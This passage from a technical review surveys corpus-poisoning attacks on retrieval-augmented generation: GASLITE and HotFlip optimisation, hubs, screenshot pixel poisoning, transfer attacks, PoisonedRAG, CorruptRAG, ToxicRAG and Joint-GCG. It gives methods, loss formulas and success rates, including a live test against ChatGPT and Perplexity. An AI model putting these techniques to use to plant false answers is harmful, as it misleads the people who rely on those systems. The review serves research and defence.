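The simulation doesn't need to search for words, so Ben-Tov and Sharif could also use it to estimate the effect of more passages than they could practically generate. Success in the broad attack kept rising past a thousand passages, although a thousand would be only about 0.01% of the corpus.

### Long vectors and the case of Contriever

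Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dot-product models were generally more vulnerable than cosine models, and that the attack worked best on models where it produced the longest vectors. The closest to a controlled comparison is between mMPNet and aMPNet, which share a base model. With ten passages per topic, the attack succeeded for 56% of queries on mMPNet, which uses the dot product, and 27% on aMPNet, which uses cosine similarity. The two models also differ in their training and in how they combine token vectors into one embedding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

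Dot-product scoring gives an attacker an advantage only if some text produces unusually long vectors. Li and colleagues measured vector lengths in an attack on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. On Contriever, the vectors of poisoned passages averaged 8.51 in length, about five times the 1.69 average for genuine passages. On Dragon+, a more recent retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%. All seven retrievers in the study use the dot product, but their vulnerability varied widely. When Li and colleagues reran Zhong and colleagues' code with 50 poisoned passages on Natural Questions, a poisoned passage reached the top 20 for 99% of questions on Contriever but only 7% on a version of DPR trained on that dataset.

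ANCE is also harder to attack than Contriever, possibly because its last step is a normalisation layer, which probably keeps all its vectors at similar lengths. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with known queries, the attacker's message alone had an average score of 698 on ANCE, and adding optimised words raised it by only 3%, to 719. On Contriever, adding optimised words raised the average from 0.46 to 3.45. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that it is still an open question why Contriever allows such long vectors and mMPNet limits them.

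Contriever is the usual test model for corpus poisoning, but success rates measured on it overstate the danger to a system that uses one of the other models. On a known topic, one GASLITE passage succeeded for nearly every query on Contriever, while the median success rate across the nine models was 29%. In the broad attack, the success rate was 94% on Contriever and at most 19% on the seven models outside its family.

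Contriever is also a weak retriever on MS MARCO, which it was not trained on. It scores 21% on nDCG@10, a measure of how well a retriever places relevant passages near the top, compared with 37% to 42% for the other eight models. When genuine passages are ranked poorly, an attacker's passages can reach the top more easily, which would explain why even query stuffing had some success there on known topics. But weak ranking cannot be the whole explanation, because Contriever-MS, which had further training on MS MARCO and scores 41%, was almost as vulnerable on known topics. The training seems to have helped only against the broad attack, which had a success rate of 54% instead of 94%.

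### Crowded embedding spaces

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so vector length can't explain the differences between models that use it. For these models, Ben-Tov and Sharif point to anisotropy, the tendency of some models to place all texts in a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated texts look similar. If directions were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, as most of these models have, two random vectors would typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. An unrelated toxic statement had an average cosine with the test queries of 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM.

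A short calculation shows why crowding could help an attacker. Let the query vectors q₁, …, qₙ have length 1 and let m be their mean. A passage placed in the direction of m has an average similarity to the queries of

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · m/‖m‖ = ‖m‖ = √(average of qᵢ · qⱼ over all pairs)

where the pairs include each query with itself. No other direction gives a higher average. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the four pairs have cosines of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. Their average is 0.8, and its square root is the 0.894 that the poisoned passage scored on both queries.

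If many queries on unrelated subjects had an average pairwise cosine of 0.7, one passage could average at most 0.84 against them, while at 0.02 it could average only 0.14. Genuine passages also score higher in a crowded space, so these figures need to be compared with the scores of the genuine passages. In two examples from Ben-Tov and Sharif for E5, the best genuine passages scored between 0.85 and 0.91, so a passage at 0.84 is close. On MiniLM, even stuffed passages at 0.62 usually missed the top ten, so a passage at 0.14 would have almost no chance.

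The measurements fit this account only in part. On four of the five cosine models, the attack by topic succeeded more often where the unrelated statement looked more similar to the queries:

| Model | Average cosine of the unrelated statement with the queries | Known topic, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 27% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 38% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 45% |
| E5 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 79% |

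Arctic is the exception, with a fairly low similarity and the highest success rate. The statement's similarity to queries is only a rough measure of crowding, since queries can lie close to one another without lying close to other text. The comparison also covers only five models, which differ in training data and design as well as in geometry. Ben-Tov and Sharif present anisotropy and the scoring rule as correlates of vulnerability and leave the cause to later work. They suggest training models to spread their embeddings more evenly, but do not test whether this would make the models harder to attack.

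### Hubs

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, such as a passage that lies close to many queries. Hubs also occur naturally in high-dimensional data. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, say that a hub typically appears in the results for 20 to 50% of queries or more, while a normal document appears in 2 to 5%.

The 2% average for normal documents cannot hold in a large corpus. If each query returns k documents from a corpus of N, the average document appears for a share k/N of queries. With ten results per query and 100,000 documents, that is 0.01%. An average of 2% would require a corpus of only 500 documents. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, measured natural hubs in a corpus of 100,000 mostly financial and medical documents. Even among the 1% of documents that appeared most often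 in search results, the median document would enter the top ten for only about 0.1% of the test queries.

Crafted hubs can reach far more queries than natural ones. Pathak and Sharma counted a vector aimed at one topic as effective only if it entered the top ten for at least 20% of that topic's queries. But natural and crafted hubs overlap in the number of queries they reach. A threshold that let through about 99% of ordinary documents caught every effective crafted hub in their main test, but it also flagged 86% of the natural ones, so a document being a hub doesn't prove that someone crafted it to be one.

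Pathak and Sharma also tested whether an attacker could target one topic without the passage being retrieved for others. They optimised vectors for one topic and penalised retrieval for the rest. Increasing the penalty also reduced retrieval within the topic, to only 7% of its queries at one setting. They link this to anisotropy, because if the average queries of different topics point in similar directions, moving a vector towards one topic also moves it towards the others. Across the five models they examined, the mean cosine similarity between a topic's average query and the average of all queries ranged from 0.47 to 0.96.

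How closely topics are linked also depends on the corpus. On a second corpus, of general web and encyclopaedia text, the same penalty still left the vector in the top ten for 41% of the topic's queries. Habler and colleagues report targeted hubs that a scan of the whole collection missed and only a scan within the topic found. Pathak and Sharma consider this compatible with their own result, since a topic whose texts lie far from those of other topics would allow such hubs.

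Most of these results concern ideal vectors, and here too the embeddings of actual text don't fully match them. Pathak and Sharma used HotFlip to write 32-token passages for the model bge-large, and the passages' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with their target vectors.

### Newer and larger models

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the tests with known queries and known topics on three newer models. GTE-ModernBERT has a more recent encoder design, while Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion) are built on large language models. For known queries, GASLITE's passage reached the top ten every time on all three. On Qwen3-Embedding, an attacker would not need the optimisation, because a passage with the query copied into it also reached the top ten every time. It ranked first for 98% of queries, compared with 96% for the optimised passage. The passage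 with the copied query reached the top ten for 80% of queries on Stella and 47% on GTE-ModernBERT.

With ten passages per topic, average success was 53% on GTE-ModernBERT, 43% on Qwen3-Embedding and 20% on Stella. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the first two as about as vulnerable as the average older model. That is accurate for GTE-ModernBERT if the two versions of Contriever are excluded, since the other seven older models average 54%, but Qwen3-Embedding is somewhat below that. Success also varied widely by topic, from 26% for the iPhone to 74% for Harry Potter on Qwen3-Embedding.

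Stella's 20% is lower than the figure for any older model, but it may overstate the model's resistance. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune GASLITE for models of this size, and they expect that tuning would raise its success. The comparison also includes only one large model, so it can't separate the effects of size, training and geometry.

All twelve models in these tests have public weights, so the results do not show how vulnerable the models behind commercial embedding services are. Keeping a model's weights private prevents an attacker from running this attack on it directly, but its embedding space could be as crowded as E5's or as spread out as MiniLM's.

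### Retrievers that read page images

Some retrievers skip text extraction and embed a screenshot of each page, which lets them use tables and figures that extraction tools often garble. Embedding screenshots also makes the attacker's search easier, because a pixel's colour, unlike a word, can change in small steps along the gradient.

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on DSE, which represents each page with one vector, and ColPali, which uses many. The collection held 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots, and the questions came from Natural Questions. They took the 100 screenshots that ranked lowest for the test questions and altered each one to bring it closer to about 30,000 training questions. Altering one screenshot took 10 minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali on a data-centre graphics processor.

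A single altered page reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen questions on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali, and the choice of starting page made little difference. When the attack instead targeted ten similar questions known in advance, the altered page ranked first every time on both retrievers. Small changes to the image were enough for the targeted attack, but the broad attack needed changes that a reader would easily notice.

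Zhuang and colleagues write that these rates are well above those for equivalent attacks on text retrievers, but this depends on the text retriever. It is true of ANCE and DPR, on which a single passage from the older attack almost never reached even the top 20. On Contriever, one passage reached the top 20 for 80% of questions in Li and colleagues' rerun.

Habler and colleagues describe an even stronger image hub, from work by Zhang and colleagues on using text captions to search for pictures. This single hub, made from 100 random queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's broad test, no text attack on a model outside the Contriever family came close to this, even with a hundred passages. One likely reason is that attackers can adjust pixels freely, though the models and collections also differ.

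The altered screenshots worked better in some collections than in others. Zhuang and colleagues optimised one on the Wikipedia questions, inserted it into ten other collections and counted how often it reached the top five. On DSE, the rate ranged from less than 0.1% to 69% across the collections with one altered screenshot, and from 3% to 89% with a hundred. One of the most resistant collections contains French documents and queries, and they suggest that its difference from the English Wikipedia material protected it. As with GASLITE, the attacker in these tests had the retriever's weights.

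## What can an attacker do without the embedding model or the exact query?

Without the embedding model's weights, an attacker gains almost nothing from strings of words optimised for a different model, but can often get the system to retrieve readable text about the question. Not knowing how users will phrase the question also weakens the attack. In two studies of readable passages, rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate by 1 to 36 percentage points.

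An attacker can sometimes compute a model's similarity scores without access to its weights. If the target system uses a commercial embedding service, anyone with an account can embed a likely question and a draft passage and compare the two vectors. An attacker who doesn't know which model the system uses has to work from a substitute model or the system's visible behaviour.

### Optimising against a substitute

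In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises a passage on a substitute model whose weights are available, then uses it against the target model. The search raises the passage's average score under the substitute, but the attack works only if the passage also scores highly under the target, which the search never measures.

Li and colleagues tested transfer among seven retrievers: Contriever, Contriever-MS, two versions of DPR, ANCE, TAS-B and Dragon+. They used HotFlip to optimise 10 or 50 passages on each model with training questions from Natural Questions, added them to that dataset's corpus, and searched it with the other six models. For most pairs of models, the share of test questions with a poisoned passage in the top 20 results was 0.0%, and the exceptions were small. By comparison, 50 passages optimised on Contriever reached 99% of questions when Contriever itself ran the search.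 Passages made with the original code and with the faster version both failed to transfer, and Li and colleagues report the same outcome on MS MARCO.

GASLITE's passages also generally transferred poorly, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found exceptions among related models. Passages transferred between Contriever and Contriever-MS, between aMPNet and mMPNet (which share a base model), and between E5 and Arctic (which was trained from E5). Transfer was weaker when the attack targeted a wide range of queries. A company that fine-tunes a public embedding model may therefore get less protection than it expects from keeping the result secret. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not design GASLITE to transfer, so their results don't show how well an attack designed to do so would work.

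An attacker can also train a substitute retriever to imitate the target. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), the attacker does this using only the documents that the system returns. The attack success rate was above 40% on two pipelines with more complex retrieval, one that reranked BM25's results with a neural model and one that combined the two kinds of search. Each test used only 50 queries, so the margin of error on each rate is about 14 percentage points either way.

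### Why readable passages transfer better

Li and colleagues suspect that passages generated with HotFlip fail on other models because the search relies heavily on one model's gradients and because models assign different vectors to the same tokens. A substitution that raises the score under one model may exploit a quirk that other models lack. Models with different tokenisers may also split the string differently.

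Retrievers are all trained to match questions with answers, so a passage that an attacker writes to read like an answer tends to score well on all of them. It also tends to contain the question's keywords, which raises its BM25 score.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *The RAG Paradox*. They had a language model write five false but natural-sounding passages for each question, using words from the question where they fitted. In one version of the test, the model had no analysis of what the retriever ranked highly. On Natural Questions, its passages still took an average of 3.2 of the top five places with BM25, 3.4 with Contriever, 4.4 with ANCE and 4.5 with BGE, another embedding model.

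Imitating genuine passages can help further. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, have a language model draft a passage and then search for better alternatives to individual tokens. Drafts that started from a question's genuine passages generally did better at the retrieval stage than drafts written from the question alone, though the latter still substantially lowered the accuracy of the system's answers.

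However, readable passages are retrieved for a narrower range of questions than optimised strings. With Contriever as the retriever, a single optimised string reached the top 20 for most of the varied questions in Natural Questions. A plausible paragraph about a pump's warranty will be close to questions about pumps and warranties, but not to questions about films. An attacker who writes readable passages therefore doesn't need the model, but does need to know what users will ask about.

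### What citations and repeated queries reveal

Many RAG systems show users the passages behind an answer so they can check it. An attacker can use those citations to learn which websites the system draws on and what kind of text it tends to retrieve. In Choi and colleagues' full method, a language model splits the question into its main phrases, examines how the retrieved documents use them, and writes the poisoned passages accordingly. The passages state a false answer as fact and call the correct one outdated.

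Analyzing the retrieved documents made only a small difference. On Natural Questions, it raised the number of places the attack took from 3.2 to 3.9 with BM25, from 3.4 to 3.7 with Contriever, and by less than 0.2 with ANCE and BGE. Most of the attack's success in retrieval came from knowing the question and writing relevant text. An outsider may find citations more useful for learning where to publish.

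With GPT-4o writing the answers, Choi and colleagues report success rates of 82–84% on Natural Questions, 92–96% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 48–63% on medical exam questions. They counted an attack as successful if the system retrieved a poisoned passage and its output lacked the correct answer, whether or not it gave the attacker's answer. Even without an attack, the correct answer was missing for 42–52% of the questions in Natural Questions, so the fall in accuracy is a fairer measure. Accuracy still fell by a large amount, from 48–58% to 15–17% on Natural Questions and from about 84% to 37–52% on the medical questions.

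Choi and colleagues also ran a small test on ChatGPT and Perplexity. They published poisoned pages on sites that the two services cite and asked questions that both had previously answered correctly. Some of the questions were about invented people, whose original profiles the researchers had also published.

| Subject | Questions | ChatGPT cited a poisoned page | ChatGPT still correct | Perplexity cited a poisoned page | Perplexity still correct |
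|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 20 | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 20 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday matters | 10 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Product reviews | 10 | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

ChatGPT was much less affected where other information was available, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its greater reliance on information from the model's training. ChatGPT's 10% for each of the last two subjects represents one question out of ten. The figures show that an outsider could influence both services in 2025, but they don't measure how often an attempt would succeed now, because both services have changed since the test.

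*CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with more access, who can revise planted documents, ask the same question repeatedly, and see the cited passages in ranked order. If two versions of a passage appear among the citations, their order shows which the retriever scores higher. The attacker can therefore improve a passage step by step without seeing a score. CtrlRAG takes replacement words from a language model to keep the text natural, and it rejects any version that loses the false claim.

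Sui and colleagues planted five documents per question and tested five language models on three datasets. On average across these combinations, the attack succeeded for 83% of questions when the attacker could see the ranking and 66% when the attacker could see only which passages the system had cited. The black-box attack of Zou and colleagues, which copies the question into the passage and uses no feedback, averaged 61% in the same tests. Most of the benefit of feedback therefore came from the order of the citations. Listing citations in an order unrelated to their rank might remove much of that benefit while still letting users check the sources.

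The attack also depends on how quickly the system indexes changes, because each comparison requires a new version of the document to enter the index. If the system copies a website once a week, each round of feedback takes a week. Choi and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, needs to publish the passages only once.

### When the wording is unknown

CtrlRAG and *The RAG Paradox* both give the attacker the exact question. To test how much this matters, Choi and colleagues had a language model reword the questions and left the poisoned passages unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 94% to 82% with BM25 and from 92% to 85% with Contriever. On HotpotQA, it fell from 97% to 93% with BM25 and from 98% to 97% with Contriever. These figures may understate how much the attack weakened. If the system has retrieved a poisoned passage,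 a missing correct answer counts towards the attacker's success, and rewording lowered the system's accuracy even without an attack, for example from 40% to 33% on Natural Questions with Contriever.

Rewording the query had a larger effect on CtrlRAG, cutting its success rate from 90% to 54%. One likely reason is that CtrlRAG tunes its passages to the ranking for one exact wording. But Sui and colleagues count only the attacker's chosen wrong answer as a success, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Rewording made no difference to another version of CtrlRAG, which tries to make answers more negative in tone. Unlike a false answer, which has to match what the user asked, a hostile instruction about a subject can work however the user phrases the question.

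An attacker who knows only the topic can target many phrasings at once, as in the GASLITE attacks on unseen queries about mortgages or Harry Potter. Those attacks used real search queries as samples. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried invented ones, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet three example queries on each topic and asking for 250 more. Passages optimised on the invented queries sometimes did about as well as those optimised on real ones. The results depended heavily on the quality of the invented queries, and the attacker still needed the embedding model's weights.

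Li and colleagues designed an attack that needs no sample queries. They clustered the passages in the corpus and used HotFlip to write poisoned passages close to the average of each cluster, assuming that users ask about what the corpus contains. On both Contriever models, poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries in both a collection of arguments and a financial collection. That is about one passage in the first and six in the second. The attack had very little effect on the two DPR models and Dragon+. It also requires different access, namely the model's weights and the text of the corpus. Li and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing only part of the corpus, but they clustered all of it.

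*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes an attack that needs neither the embedding model nor the exact query. It criticises earlier attacks for requiring the attacker to watch a conversation, write a passage for the query and insert it in time, which an operator could prevent by delaying or freezing updates to the corpus. This objection is fair for a single unpredictable query but matters less for common questions, such as one about a pump's warranty, because an attacker can anticipate them and plant the passage months earlier. The paper claims that DirtyRAG can carry any message the attacker chooses and withstand standard defences, but its abstract gives no success rate.

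*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) also proposes an attack for an unknown retriever and unknown queries, and *Someone Hid It* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for retrievers built on large language models.

### Which results apply to an outsider

The table compares what each attacker knew and could do. Every attacker could add documents to the corpus.

| Study | Knowledge of the retriever | Knowledge of the question | Other access | Result |
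|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, transfer | Weights of a different model | Sample questions | None | Top 20 for 0.0% of questions on most pairs of models |
| Li and colleagues, no queries | Weights | None | Text of the corpus | Top 20 for over 80% on Contriever models, very little effect on DPR and Dragon+ |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, invented queries | Weights | Topic and three examples | None | Sometimes close to the results with real queries |
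| Sui and colleagues, ranking visible | None | Exact wording | Repeated queries, ranked citations, revision of documents | Attacker's answer in 48% to 92% of cases |
| Sui and colleagues, ranking hidden | None | Exact wording | Repeated queries, unranked citations, revision of documents | Attacker's answer in 40% to 88% of cases |
| Choi and colleagues, offline | None | Exact wording | Retrieved documents | Correct answer missing in 48% to 96% of cases |
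| Choi and colleagues, live services | None | Exact wording | Citations and their sources | Poisoned page cited for 10% to 100% of questions |

Choi and colleagues' live test, though small, is the closest match for an attacker who can publish on a website that a system indexes. CtrlRAG's higher rates apply only if that attacker can also revise the page repeatedly and see the citations in ranked order. They don't apply to a customer whose support ticket enters the corpus when it closes, because the customer usually can't revise the ticket.

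Except in the transfer test, every result in the table for an attacker without the retriever's weights assumes that the attacker knows the exact question. An attacker who can guess only the subject should succeed less often. The paraphrase tests indicate only roughly how much less often, because a reworded question still asks for the same fact. In the transfer test, the attacker had neither the target model's weights nor the exact wording, and the attack failed on most pairs of models. But that test used optimised strings, so it doesn't show how well readable text would work under the same conditions.

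## When does a retrieved poisoned passage change the answer?

A poisoned passage that reaches the model usually changes the answer if it makes a readable case for a different one and the other passages do little to contradict it. A string of nonsense almost never leads the model to the attacker's answer, although it may still keep the model from giving the correct one. When genuine passages contradict the poisoned ones, the attack's success depends heavily on what the poisoned passages say. In one comparison, two attacks were about equally good at getting their passages retrieved, but one succeeded for 11% of questions and the other for 50%.

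### Two conditions for each passage

Zou and colleagues start from the attacker's overall aim, which is to maximise the share of target questions that the system answers as the attacker wants. From this they derive two conditions for a poisoned passage P, written for question Q and chosen answer R:

- Retrieval condition: P is among the k passages that the retriever returns for Q.
- Generation condition: the model answers R when it reads Q with P as its only context.

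PoisonedRAG treats two conditions as necessary for an attack to succeed. The poisoned passage P must be retrieved, and P must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer when it is the only context. The second condition is more of a practical substitute for testing P alongside the genuine passages retrieved with it, because the attacker cannot see which ones those will be. A passage that works alone can still fail when others contradict it.

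The conditions for retrieval and generation can also conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which doesn't support any answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage by joining two texts, P = S ⊕ I, where S is meant to get the passage retrieved and I is meant to make the model generate the attacker's answer.

The attacker first produces I by asking a language model (GPT-4 in the main tests) for a false account of about 30 words, then checks whether a model that reads only this account answers R. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for another account, up to 50 times. On average, one to three attempts were enough. The attacker then adds S, which must raise the passage's rank without weakening the account. In the black-box setting, S is the question itself. In the white-box setting, the attacker starts from the question and uses HotFlip to maximise sim(f(Q),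 g(S ⊕ I)).

### PoisonedRAG's main result

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets, all with short factual answers. For each question, they added five poisoned passages to the corpus, and the retriever returned five passages. On Natural Questions, whose corpus held 2,681,468 genuine passages, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of questions when PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Across the three datasets and eight language models, its success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

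White-box access added little, with success rates from 74% to 99%. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's substitutions slightly distort the meaning of some passages, and that an intact copy of the question may help change the model's answer.

On Natural Questions, the black-box attack's passages filled 96% of the five retrieval slots, so its 97% success rate was measured with little genuine evidence in the context. The attack succeeded less often when genuine passages made up most of the context. The system also answered only 70% of these questions correctly without an attack, so some successes replaced one wrong answer with another.

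The attack's black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers.

### Nonsense, and what the model already knows

In the earlier comparison of simpler attacks, strings optimised only for retrieval can fill the context and still succeed for just 1% of questions. Optimising only for the chosen answer also works poorly. Zou and colleagues did this with an adapted version of GCG, a method that searches for text to make a language model produce a given output. On Natural Questions, its strings never reached the top five retrieved passages, and its success rate was 2%.

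A low attack success rate doesn't mean the user gets the correct answer. If nonsense fills the context, the model has to answer from memory, which its instructions may rule out, or decline to answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) examined this stage separately from retrieval. The attacker rewrites passages after the retriever has chosen them, for instance by compromising a cache, but cannot change which passages the retriever returns. The system gave three passages to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and told it to answer only from them or reply that there was not enough information. The 37 distinct questions concerned well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower.

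The model answered correctly in 77.6% of runs with unaltered passages, and in 83.7% with no passages and permission to use its own knowledge. When Fasolino supplied three true passages on unrelated subjects under the original instructions, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions without passages. Retrieved nonsense could plausibly have the same effect under such strict instructions, though Fasolino tested only readable text.

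Fasolino then applied rules to the relevant passages that swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations. The table groups the runs by how many of the three passages the rules changed. "Correct answers lost" is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong answers or refusals. The other two columns count all runs.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answer repeats a false detail | Model declines to answer |
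|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Much of the damage came from lost answers, and the model repeated the false detail far less often. In 57.6% of the cases where it did repeat one, it also declined to commit to an answer. One reason may be that simple substitutions leave contradictions, such as a tower in "Madrid, Germany". Fasolino notes that an attacker could avoid these contradictions by using a language model to write consistent passages.

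The rules could alter a passage only if it contained something to swap or negate, so the rows contain different mixes of questions. The number of altered passages therefore does not fully explain the increase from row to row. In the first row, where the model saw unaltered text, it declined to answer in 31.3% of runs, compared with 12.2% in the separate test with unaltered passages. The estimate in the last row is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.5% to 92.0%.

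Fasolino concludes that retrieved text replaces the model's knowledge instead of competing with it. The results fit this conclusion when the model is told to use only the context, but the study did not test a looser instruction. By contrast, in Choi and colleagues' live test, ChatGPT still answered most questions correctly when information about the subject was widely available.

### One passage against several genuine ones

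An attacker who can place only one passage has to overcome whatever else the retriever returns. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five genuine passages for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant, so a single false passage may be contradicted by only one or two others.

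CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses one passage per question. Like PoisonedRAG's passages, it includes the question so that it will be retrieved. The rest contradicts the genuine evidence by describing the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. In a second version, a language model rewrites this into connected prose, which is meant to affect related questions too. The attacker needs no access to the retriever or the language model but has to know the exact question and its correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker can usually get the correct answer by asking the system beforehand.

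They compared CorruptRAG with other attacks, allowing each one passage among the five that the model read. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Content of the single passage | Passage retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| String optimised for retrieval | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99% | 69% | 52% |
| Question and an instruction to give the chosen answer | 90% | 85% | 67% |
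| CorruptRAG, first version | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 98% | 95% | 85% |

The retriever returned PoisonedRAG's and CorruptRAG's passages almost equally often, so the gap in their success rates, 37 points on GPT-4o for the first version, comes from what the passages contain. Rearranging the parts of the first version's passage cut its success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 78%, although the retriever still returned the passage for 98% of questions.

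Over three datasets and four OpenAI models, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG with one passage. More genuine text did little to reduce CorruptRAG's success, which stayed about the same when the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30. On Natural Questions, a defence meant to outweigh poisoned text with correct text reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14%, but reduced that of CorruptRAG's first version only from 97% to 80%.

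*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an outdated answer with a single passage that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly changed it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. A language model checks whether the passage produces the attacker's chosen answer and revises the passage if it doesn't. The attacker knows the question and can add one document, but does not query the target system.

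The attack succeeded for 86% to 91% of questions on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. But Lu and colleagues searched only small samples of these corpora. For Natural Questions, they indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones, one for each target question. This made retrieval very easy, so the results are weak evidence that a poisoned passage would be found among millions.

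The MS MARCO sample, with 9,139 genuine passages, was a harder test of retrieval. At least one poisoned passage reached the top five for 66% of questions, and when one did, the attack nearly always changed the answer. Lu and colleagues counted poisoned passages written for other questions as retrieved, so the retrieval rate for the intended passages may have been lower.

ToxicRAG matched or beat the best competing attack in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, by 0 to 11 percentage points. These margins are too small to establish that it is better, because each result comes from one run and different attacks may have been tested on different questions. In a separate run that Lu and colleagues reported on Natural Questions, with the same language model, retriever and settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 71% of questions instead of 88%, a larger difference than any of the margins.

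### Optimising for the retriever and the language model together

The attacks described so far use ordinary prose to satisfy the generation condition. In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead optimise a passage for both conditions at once. They assume the attacker has the weights of both the retriever and the language model and can see the passages retrieved for the target question.

The method adds 32 tokens to a poisoned passage and changes them step by step to minimise

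loss = (1 − α) · z · L_gen + α · L_ret

Here L_ret is the negative cosine similarity between the question and the passage, so it falls as the passage becomes easier to retrieve. L_gen is −log Pr(R | Q, retrieved passages), which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the chosen answer. The factor z is 1 if the poisoned passage is in the top-k and 0 otherwise, so L_gen counts only when the passage is retrieved.

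The weight α depends on the passage's lead in the ranking. Let m be its score minus the best genuine passage's score, divided by the average gap between neighbouring retrieved passages. Then

α = 1 / (1 + e^m)

If the two passages tie, m is 0 and the objectives have equal weight. If the poisoned passage leads by two average gaps, α drops to about 0.12, and the search mainly optimizes for the answer. If it trails by the same amount, α is about 0.88, and the search mainly optimizes for retrieval.

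Retrievers and language models usually have different vocabularies and split the same text into different tokens, so their gradients don't correspond token by token. Wang and colleagues train a mapping between the two vocabularies and then match the gradients character by character. This is the most elaborate part of their method, but removing it lowered the success rate by only 0 to 2.3 percentage points.

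With one poisoned passage per question, Joint-GCG succeeded for 87% to 99% of questions on Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, compared with 27% to 60% for the same passages before optimisation. Better retrieval explains only part of this gain. On MS MARCO with Contriever and Llama3, the retriever returned 98% of the unoptimised passages, but only 51% of the attacks succeeded. Optimisation raised retrieval to 100% and success to 94%. LIAR, an earlier method that optimises for the retriever first and the language model second, reached 89% in the same test, so most of this gain doesn't require joint optimisation.

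The attack was much weaker when Wang and colleagues relaxed its assumptions. When they optimised against synthetic passages instead of the real retrieved ones, success in this test fell from 94% to 62%, not far above the 51% for unoptimised text. Passages written for Llama3 succeeded for 41% of questions on Qwen2, as did passages written for Qwen2 on Llama3. On GPT-4o, optimisation improved on the original passages by only 2%. An outsider who knows neither the retriever nor the generator would therefore gain little from Joint-GCG, and CorruptRAG's plain text is the more relevant threat.

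### Thirteen attacks in one set-up

Each of these papers tests its own attack under conditions its authors chose. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and two expanded versions of each. The expanded versions contain more passages that give the correct answer and lie close to the question. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Five of the benchmark's authors also worked on CorruptRAG, so the benchmark is not an independent test of that attack.

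The table shows success rates on Natural Questions, with retrieval F1 scores in brackets. F1 combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of poisoned passages that are retrieved, so it can reach 100% only when the number of poisoned passages equals the number of passages retrieved. Several attacks, including CorruptRAG, reached 100% on HotpotQA, so this comparison apparently did not limit CorruptRAG to one poisoned passage per question.

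| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% (96%) | 15% (53%) | 5% (24%) |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

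Adding correct passages weakened every attack in the table, partly because it pushed poisoned passages out of the results. In the large expansion, the retriever returned hardly any poisoned passages from CorruptRAG's first version, so its failure there does not show how the model handles conflicting evidence.

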